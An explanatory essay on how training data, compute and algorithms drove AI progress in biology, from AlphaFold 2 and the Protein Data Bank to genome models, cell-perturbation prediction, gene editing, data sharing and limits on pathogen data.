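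AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 distinct protein chains, taken from structures released by April 2018. *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, published around that time, put the cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank archive at more than $13 billion. Such estimates assume an average of $100,000 per structure, according to RCSB PDB's *Impact*. A separate estimate in *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* uses about $70,000, which would lower the total to about $9 billion. Both prices are rough averages, and a difficult protein can cost far more than a simple one.

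The structures were useful for training because scientists had agreed to share them in a common form. Submission was voluntary at first. After researchers petitioned for a stricter rule, an international committee published guidelines in 1989. Most journals gradually stopped accepting papers whose authors had not deposited their structures. From 2008, crystallographers also had to submit the underlying X-ray data, which let the archive's staff check each structure against the measurements. A machine-readable format developed in the 1990s eventually replaced one designed for punch cards.

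Berman and Burley calculate that checking and archiving a new structure cost about $420 in 2023, less than 1% of the cost of determining even an inexpensive one.

### What sequences reveal about structure

AlphaFold 2 also relied on protein sequences from many species. Related proteins usually keep the same shape even after their sequences have diverged. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes to match, so over millions of years such pairs tend to change together. Researchers can line up the related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for positions that vary together, which are probably close in space.

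One of AlphaFold 2's databases, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), contained 2.2 billion protein sequences grouped into 66 million families. Many of the sequences came from DNA in soil and seawater samples. Biologists had collected most of this material for other purposes, so structure prediction benefited from an unrelated fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

### The algorithm and its computing power

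AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where available, the structures of similar proteins. Its network keeps one table for the alignment and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each table updates the other over 48 rounds. Some of these updates enforce consistent geometry. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third.

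A second part of the network turns the pair table into atom positions. The system then feeds its result back in and repeats the process several times. Earlier systems reduced the alignment to summary statistics, predicted distances from those, and used a separate program to assemble the structure. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions directly, so training can use the error in the final structure to correct every step.

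DeepMind trained each AlphaFold model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, each run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/200 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. An academic-led group later reproduced the system as OpenFold using about 50,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $100,000 at $2 an hour. A full training run thus costs about as much as measuring one of the 132,000 protein structures in the training data. Neither the compute estimate nor the cost estimate includes the compute DeepMind used to test designs.

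### The CASP contest

Structure prediction also had a trusted common test, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years, its organisers give research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have recently measured but not yet published. The groups have about three weeks to submit predictions. Because the answers are unpublished, it is hard to score well by memorising known structures.

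The main score, GDT_TS, measures how much of a prediction lies close to the measured structure. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as an average over four distances:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its measured position, and the other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is their average, 89.5. Roughly, a score of 70 means the overall shape is right, and a score of 90 means most atomic details are right too.

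| Contest | Best system | Median score, proteins unlike any known structure | Median score, all proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | Best entry | about 40 | |
| CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 87.0 | 92.4 |

AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, one assessor concluded, before learning who had made the predictions, that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

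AlphaFold 2 did poorly on five of about 100 proteins. Three were parts of larger complexes. Researchers had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which is usually done in solution, so AlphaFold 2 may partly have learned which shapes proteins take in crystals. NMR structures can also be less accurate, which would make a correct prediction look wrong.

### Taking away sequences and structures

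Jumper and colleagues tested how much the sequence databases mattered by repeating the CASP14 predictions without some of them. Leaving out BFD lowered the average score by 0.4 points, leaving out MGnify lowered it by 0.7, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, so each database could largely make up for the loss of the other. The scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

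The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm and found that many components contributed to its accuracy. Jumper and colleagues report that training on synthetic data improved accuracy considerably. They used an early version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch. Three-quarters of its training examples came from these predictions and a quarter from the PDB. The new network often saw only part of a protein or its alignment, so it could not just reproduce the old network's predictions. The method turned sequences, which are cheap to obtain, into training examples, but it needed a network that had already learned from measured structures.

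In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) retrained their copy of AlphaFold on much smaller sets of protein structures. Some sets were random samples, while others contained only certain types of fold, or mostly helices (coils) or mostly sheets (strands lying side by side), the two common building patterns in proteins. The team scored the predicted structures from 0 to 1 by how well distances between nearby amino acids matched the measured ones.

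| Training structures | Protein chains | Score after short training |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of fold types | 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of fold types | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mostly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |
| Mostly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |

Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. A random sample of 1,000 chains gave better results than 2,000 chains from a narrow range of folds, and 10,000 varied chains were better than 21,100 made mostly of sheets. Even so, the network did surprisingly well on types of structure that were rare in its training data.

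Trained on 1,000 chains, OpenFold scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13, although DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that OpenFold's design was 100 times as data-efficient. The comparison favors OpenFold, because the two scores come from different proteins and CASP chooses unusually difficult ones. The small-data runs were also short, so they do not show whether 10,000 structures would be enough to reach 0.90, OpenFold's score after full training on all the data.

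### How much of the success came from data

Most of the improvement between 2018 and 2020 came from a better algorithm. The PDB grew only modestly in those two years, every group at CASP14 could download the same structures, and several also used BFD. DeepMind's larger budget for experiments may have helped, but the better design still got far more out of the same archive.

The data may still have been important. At $100,000 each, even 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion, and a developer without a large archive to choose from might not get such a varied sample. The PDB already held 10,000 structures in 1999, but they covered fewer kinds of protein, and the huge sequence databases did not yet exist.

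OpenFold's experiments also reduced only one of the two main sources of data, the measured structures. The network still received full alignments of related sequences, which contain a lot of information about structure. Before AlphaFold, researchers had predicted some structures from alignments without training on any measured ones. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore caution that nobody had shown the design would work on problems where related sequences don't provide this information. A good algorithm greatly reduced the number of measured structures needed, but only in a field that had another, much larger source of data.

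### Proteins with few relatives or several shapes

AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Beyond about 100, more sequences help little. According to *A practical guide to FAIR data management*, AlphaFold 2 often does badly on "orphan" proteins, which have no known relatives, and on antibodies, which vary too much for their relatives to be a good guide. Other molecules have far fewer measured structures than proteins do. When Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, the PDB held only 1,664 structures of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery.

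AlphaFold 2 also has a weakness with proteins that change shape. The PDB often contains only one of their shapes, and AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the one most likely to appear there. Bryant and Noé built a system called CFold by retraining the network without the alternative shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that CFold then predicted 57% of those shapes correctly. Most successes involved small or moderate changes, and CFold consistently failed on fold-switching proteins, which completely rebuild part of their structure.

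AlphaFold 2 itself had predicted some of those alternative shapes. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold to test whether AlphaFold 2 had learned general rules of folding or had been trained on those shapes. CFold's failures support the second explanation.

### Binding of drug molecules

Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, predict how a protein and a small molecule such as a drug fit together. Alignments help less here because evolution has left no record of how a protein would bind a newly invented molecule, so the models depend more on measured examples of binding.

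In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 protein–molecule structures released after the models' training data ended. They found that accuracy fell sharply as the structures became less similar to the training examples, and concluded that the models had largely memorised how molecules bind. A later release date is therefore not enough to make a test difficult, because many new structures closely resemble old ones.

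Walters reports in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that two later models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, did well on several other tests but still struggled with unfamiliar complexes. But such models can be useful for a protein that researchers already know well. In a test on one coronavirus protein, AlphaFold 3 and two rivals each placed more than half of several hundred new molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions.

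More measured structures would probably help. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies already hold 100,000 or more unpublished structures of proteins bound to small molecules, many of which no longer have commercial value as secrets. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports that the public database grew from about 300,000 predicted structures in 2021 to more than 214 million, but these are a poor substitute for measurements because a model trained on them could also learn AlphaFold's mistakes. They do make new measurements easier, because crystallographers can use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data.

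### Protein language models

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences alone. Developers hide some amino acids and train the model to fill them in, or train it to predict the next one, as with text. Meta's ESM-2 models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the hidden amino acids, fell from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest. Random guessing among the 20 amino acids would give a perplexity of 20, so the largest model's uncertainty was about the same as guessing among six.

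Larger ESM-2 models also captured more about protein structure. Meta used them to build ESMFold, which predicts a structure without an alignment. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* still recommends AlphaFold 2 for most individual proteins, but language models when a protein has no alignment or when someone needs a very large number of predictions.

Scaling has helped much less with predicting the effects of mutations. The usual benchmark is ProteinGym, which *Tranception* (2022) introduced. It uses experiments in which researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. The current version has 217 such experiments on substitutions, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). A common way to score a mutation is

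score = ln(P_new) − ln(P_original)

P_new and P_original are the probabilities the model gives to the new and the original amino acid at that position. If they are 2% and 40%, the score is −3.0, which suggests a harmful mutation. The benchmark compares the model's ranking of the variants with the measured ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

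ESM-2's average correlation rises to about 0.41 at 650 million parameters, then falls to about 0.40 at 15 billion. The larger model is better at predicting natural sequences but no better at predicting which mutations do harm. A likely reason is that a sequence can be common in the data because of a species' ancestry, or because biologists have sequenced many of its close relatives, rather than because it works best. A model that fits the sequences more closely may also fit more of these effects. *Tranception* warns that the relationship between natural selection and laboratory measurements is complex.

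Developers have tried several ways round this limit. The Tranception model looks up related sequences when it makes a prediction, which gives it evolutionary context without more parameters. *ProtLingo* (2026) describes a compact model, with a separate memory and specialised sub-networks, that did better on ProteinGym than the 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2.

Others have changed the training data. The company Profluent selected proteins from a set of 3.4 billion, partly for variety, and used them to train its ProGen3 models, which have up to 46 billion parameters. In laboratory tests, the larger models produced workable proteins from a wider range of families. They also gained more from further training on protein measurements, so scale may still help once a model has the right data.

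*ProTEUS* (2026) goes further by training directly on measured mutations, combined with evolutionary and structural information. Another model, PoET-2, reached a correlation of 0.861 when ProTEUS's developers gave it similar training. These results are not comparable with ESM-2's 0.4, because ESM-2 was not trained on measurements of mutations. The algorithm still mattered. In one version of ProTEUS, removing a component that focuses the network on the mutated positions lowered the correlation from 0.840 to 0.606.

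## Genomes, cells and gene editing: where measurements are scarce

Biologists can read DNA cheaply, and public databases hold trillions of letters of it. Genome models, which train on DNA alone, have therefore grown to the size of mid-sized language models. Finding out what a change to that DNA does inside a living cell takes an experiment, and the result may hold for only one kind of cell. Models that predict how cells respond to a change therefore have much less data to train on, and in 2025 several of the best known did no better than simple averages.

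### What a genome model learns from DNA

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, often as the first step in making a protein. A genome model learns by predicting the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns from text.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built the genome model Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the 40-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the compute used for Chinchilla and about 750 times that used for an AlphaFold 2 model. Evo 2 had about 230 letters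 for every parameter, so its developers did not run short of DNA sequence data.

Researchers use Evo 2's probabilities to score mutations, as they do with protein language models. The training data had no gene labels, yet Evo 2 assigns especially low probabilities to mutations in the three-letter signal that starts a protein's instructions. Within a gene, its scores follow a pattern that repeats every three letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and the third letter often makes no difference to the protein. Evo 2 also learned that single-celled organisms called ciliates use a different signal to end a protein, though it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA to apply the right rule.

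Training on more DNA did not always help. Most of the DNA in plants and animals lies outside genes, and when Brixi and colleagues trained a model on whole raw genomes, it did poorly on later tests. As with web text, careful selection made the data more useful. The team gave more weight to DNA in and near genes and counted errors in repetitive stretches only a tenth as much as usual.

### What DNA alone does not teach

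A liver cell and a nerve cell contain almost the same DNA but use different genes. Regulatory DNA, most of it outside genes, helps determine which genes a cell uses and how strongly. Regulatory DNA matters for medicine because more than 98% of observed human genetic variation lies outside the parts of genes that encode proteins (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*).

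Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* why training models to predict the letters of a sequence works less well for regulatory DNA than for proteins. Evolution preserves what regulatory DNA does more than its exact letters, so very different sequences can have the same effect. Few of the letters matter, so a model trained to predict every letter is trained mostly on ones that don't. The same sequence can also have different effects in different cells.

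Two tests of genome models support this account. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examined promoters, the sequences where a cell starts copying a gene. Five models had learned that promoters contain many As and Ts, but not where the important signals belong. The 1-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 scored promoters higher when a signal was in the wrong place, and a biophysical model with 100 parameters did better. The full Evo 2, which is 40 times larger, might do better too. In *The Dark Regulome* (2026), two DNA language models responded most strongly to transposable elements, repetitive sequences that can copy themselves around the genome. Enformer, a model trained on laboratory measurements, responded most strongly to promoters and other known control sequences.

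Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome also learns from measurements. It takes a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements, such as how much RNA a tissue makes from each gene. Avsec and colleagues found that it matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what mutations do. But it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. For 17,675 variants that change gene activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects. When the researchers compared only the size of the effects, the correlation fell to 0.10.

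The two kinds of model can work together. Brixi and colleagues wanted to design DNA that would be open (accessible to a cell's proteins) in some places and closed in others. At each step, Evo 2 generated many 128-letter continuations, Enformer and a similar model predicted which would be open, and the program kept the best and continued from there. Using more compute to sample more candidates improved the designs, but only because models trained on measurements could score them. When collaborators put the DNA into mouse stem cells, the measured pattern closely matched the intended one, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

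Other designs failed more often. Only 4 of 24 sequences designed to be open in one human cell line but not another produced more than a twofold difference. Arc also used Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of 285 worked. These viruses have only 11 genes, and Arc had first trained the model further on thousands of similar genomes.

### How a perturbation experiment works

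In a perturbation experiment, researchers change something in a cell and measure what happens. One common method, Perturb-seq, tests many genes at once by using the gene-editing system CRISPR to turn one gene up or down in each cell of a large mixed population. Researchers then measure the RNA in each cell, which shows how active its other genes are, and read a label that identifies the altered gene. The measurement destroys the cell, so they have to compare groups of altered and unaltered cells instead of following one cell over time.

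*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two such datasets, with 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations. Each covered more than 170,000 cells, or roughly 110 to 160 per perturbation. Counting cells makes the data look more plentiful than they are, because another thousand cells with the same altered gene give a more precise average but provide no information about a gene that nobody has altered.

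### Deep learning against simple baselines

Several developers have trained large general-purpose models, called foundation models, on RNA measurements from millions of mostly unperturbed cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another and could then predict the results of experiments nobody had done. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025).

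In the first test, the models had to predict what happens when researchers turn up two genes together. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor added the two separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

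All three terms are on a logarithmic scale. If a third gene normally has an activity of 2.0, which rises to 3.0 when researchers turn up A and to 2.5 when they turn up B, the formula adds the two increases and predicts 3.5 when they turn up both. It uses no data on genes turned up in pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

Adding the effects of individual changes cannot predict interactions, where two changes together have an effect that neither would suggest alone. About 4% of the measurements showed an interaction. The deep-learning models were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicted no change from normal cells. Three of the models predicted nearly the same result for every perturbation.

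In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was not altered in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of all the training perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on perturbations in a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells helped only slightly. A modest set of experiments that altered genes was therefore more useful than millions of observations of undisturbed cells.

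The comparison used only four datasets, all from cell lines adapted to the laboratory. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also limited further training of the models to three days, so longer training might have helped some of them.

### Replies and larger datasets

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* extended the comparison to ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well as established methods. Averages can score well because many perturbations have similar effects, such as slowing the cell's growth. A model can then predict most of a perturbation's effect without any information about the particular gene.

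Defenders of the large models reply that the tests used the wrong measures. A drug researcher may care less about the average error over a thousand genes than about which few genes change most. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models do better on some measures used in several newer comparisons, and describes the question as open. A newer paper, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, reports that a simple method matched or beat deep models on four datasets when predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

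Much larger datasets could change the result. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, treated with roughly 380 drugs at several doses. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Billion Cells Project aims for ten times as many cells. Arc trained its State model on large perturbation datasets and reported that it distinguished the effects of different perturbations better than earlier models did. Arc also started an annual Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, which gives the field a common test, as CASP did for protein structure.

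Training on more cell lines should help a model predict how a known drug acts in a new kind of cell, and the success of pretraining on another cell line supports this. Predicting the effects of a new drug is harder. Each drug counts as one example for that task, so Tahoe-100M provides only about 380 examples, however many cells it contains.

### Data for gene editing

Gene editing is a partial exception to the scarcity of measurements. In the most common form of CRISPR editing, a protein called Cas9 cuts DNA at a place that matches a short guide RNA. The cell then repairs the cut, often adding or losing a few letters. Researchers want to predict how well a guide will work, where else Cas9 might cut and how the repair will change the DNA.

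One experiment can test thousands of guides, because DNA sequencing can identify both the guide and the result. *Comprehensive Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* says FORECasT's developers made 41,630 pairs of guides and target sequences and recorded more than a billion repair outcomes. The average of about 24,000 outcomes per pair is enough to estimate how often each kind of repair occurs. FORECasT learns to predict those frequencies from the DNA sequence around the cut.

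O'Brien, Burgio and Bauer (2020) warn in *Domain-specific introduction to machine learning terminology, pitfalls and opportunities* that researchers can easily overestimate the accuracy of models that predict where Cas9 will cut, and struggle to combine data from different experiments. For example, if Cas9 cuts only 1% of the places that resemble its target, a model that always predicts "no cut" is 99% accurate but misses every cut.

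Developers can also use AI to design the editor itself. Bacteria have evolved a huge variety of CRISPR systems to defend themselves against viruses. The company Profluent collected more than a million of these systems from microbial DNA and trained a protein language model on them. The model generated new proteins resembling Cas9, and the company tested them in human cells. One of them, OpenCRISPR-1, differs from the usual Cas9 at about 400 positions. Profluent reported that it edited intended sites about as well as the usual Cas9 and unintended sites much less often.

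The language model needed no measurements of editing to produce a working gene editor, because natural selection had already removed most sequences that did not work. Profluent still needed laboratory tests to find the best candidate. This approach suits functions with many naturally evolved examples, but there is no comparable natural record of how human cells respond to a new drug.

### RAND Europe's study of drivers

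In *Machine Learning and gene editing at the helm of a societal evolution*, a study by the research organisation RAND Europe, Zakaria, Marler and colleagues (2023) examined what drives machine learning and gene editing as the two technologies combine. They reviewed publications and policies and interviewed experts. They listed 58 possible drivers, then cut these to seven in an internal scoring exercise. The table compares the seven with the drivers of AI progress in general.

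| RAND's driver | Closest general driver |
|---|---|
| Data sharing and access to technology | Data |
| Market demand and business incentives | Investment |
| Demand from society | Investment |
| Military interest | Investment and policy |
| Relations between leading states | Policy |
| Public attitudes | Policy |
| Pace of innovation | None, since this is the result to explain |

RAND used the seven drivers to write three scenarios for 2045, and 13 experts then proposed policies for them in a half-day game. RAND did not measure how much any driver contributed, and it acknowledges that other experts might have chosen different drivers.

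Computing hardware did not make the final list, but Zakaria and colleagues expected limited computing capacity to hold the field back, and they also named data, skills and ethics as barriers. On commercialisation, they found strong investment but immature products. The 66 technologies they assessed averaged 4.4 on a nine-point readiness scale, about the stage of a successful laboratory test. They found almost no policy written for the two technologies together.

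The study recommends that governments regulate who can obtain the underlying data. Zakaria and colleagues argue that hardware and software change faster than regulators can adapt, while the main classes of data stay the same and can be archived.

The diagnosis has held up better for data than for hardware. Evo 2's developers found enough computing power for one of the largest training runs in biology, while models of cells still lack suitable experimental data. The recommendation is harder to judge, because researchers who are short of data need more sharing, and regulating access usually reduces it. Regulators also cannot recall data once they are public. Users had downloaded Evo 2's training data more than 48,000 times by the model's first anniversary, according to Arc.

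### Cost and automated laboratories

The number of possible experiments grows much faster than any budget. Suppose a measurement costs 10 cents per cell and each perturbation needs 100 cells. Turning off about 20,000 human genes one at a time in one cell type would cost $200,000 in total. Testing every pair would take about 200 million perturbations, 20 billion cells and $2 billion. A billion cells would cover only 5% of the pairs, in one cell type and under one set of conditions.

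Laboratories therefore need to choose better experiments as well as make them cheaper. Nagai and colleagues propose a loop in which a model identifies the perturbations whose effects it is least able to predict, a laboratory performs them, and the results improve the model. Robots can shorten each round. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. That task suited automation unusually well because the reactions took place outside living cells and each gave a simple measure of success. Experiments on human cells are harder to automate because the cells take days to grow and they respond in thousands of ways.

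### Incompatible data and missing failures

Data from different laboratories are hard to combine. Zakaria and colleagues found that laboratories collect, store and process cells differently and often do not record how. Differences in which genes were measured can also prevent a comparison. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could not test one foundation model on three of their four datasets because it required measurements of genes that those datasets mostly lacked.

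Shared standards would help, as they did for the Protein Data Bank, but biologists have not agreed on them for most kinds of cell data. In March 2026, the British government and the University of Edinburgh brought together more than 80 specialists from Britain and the United States to discuss the problem. Boucsein (2026), in *AI for Engineering Biology*, reports that they often could not say what data suitable for AI should look like, although laboratories were already producing a lot of data. Arc uses AI agents to find published single-cell data and process them in the same way, which repairs some of the inconsistency but cannot restore details that nobody recorded.

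Failed experiments are missing for different reasons. According to Boucsein, journals rarely want them, and companies keep them secret because knowing what does not work is a commercial advantage. A model needs examples of failure to learn which designs are likely to fail. Of Arc's 285 virus designs, 269 did not work, and a model trained only on the 16 successes would have no examples of the mistakes to avoid. The specialists in the discussion agreed that failures were valuable, but they did not measure how much such data would improve a model.

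### Privacy, secrecy and pooled training

A person's DNA can reveal ancestry, health risks and information about relatives. *Reconstructing the complex architecture of the genome with molecular scissors* warns that insurers or employers could misuse genetic data, and recommends informed consent, encryption and sharing no more data than necessary. These protections make it slower to assemble large medical datasets, especially across borders. At the Edinburgh meeting, participants also complained that licences for health data were often unclear.

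Companies have a financial reason to withhold data. Boucsein notes that once someone has trained a model on a dataset, most of the commercial value goes to the model's owner, leaving little for whoever paid for the experiments.

Federated learning is a way around both problems. Each company or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which combines them. In the MELLODDY project, which ended in 2022, ten drug companies trained a shared model this way on more than 2.6 billion measurements of how molecules behave in laboratory tests. All ten got better predictions than from their own data alone, but the gains were mostly modest. The method does not solve the problem of incompatible measurements, and the parameter changes can reveal some information about the data unless the partners add further protection.

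### Public programmes

Public funding has already produced some of the most useful data. According to Nagai and colleagues, models like AlphaGenome were possible because of ENCODE, an international project to map the working parts of the genome. ENCODE measured many cell types with agreed methods and published the results, which few companies would have had a reason to do.

Britain's AI for Science Strategy and the US Genesis Mission both make data for AI a priority. Boucsein reports that ordinary research grants are poorly suited to collecting it because they support single groups for a few years, while a useful collection may take decades to build. The specialists in Edinburgh disagreed about what to measure. Some wanted data on basic biology first, while others thought engineers could make progress without understanding the biology and preferred data from engineered cells. Ahlmann-Eltze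 and colleagues' results favour experiments that change cells over further observation, but they do not show which cells to change.

### Limits on pathogen data

Data that help researchers fight a disease could also help someone use it to cause harm. Some biosecurity specialists therefore propose leaving most biological data open but restricting access to a small class of data about dangerous pathogens. Approved researchers could still use the restricted data under supervision.

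Evo 2 provides some evidence that withholding training data works as a safeguard. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and Brixi and colleagues found that the model's scores did not correlate with how well the proteins of human viruses function. They also caution that further training could undo the protection, so withholding data is not enough by itself if others can obtain it.

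The objection is that the same gap makes the model useless for legitimate work on those viruses. Zakaria and colleagues list faster vaccine development and prediction of how viruses evolve among the main benefits of AI in biology, and both need data on pathogens. Approval also takes time, which matters most during an outbreak, and small laboratories may struggle most to meet the requirements. In one of RAND's scenarios, strict controls push research into a black market.

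How much a limit would slow research depends mainly on how narrowly governments draw it. Most of the models described here learn from human cells, bacteria or harmless laboratory viruses, so a rule confined to dangerous pathogens would barely affect them. A general rule on genetic data, which is closer to RAND's recommendation, would restrict the field's scarcest input.
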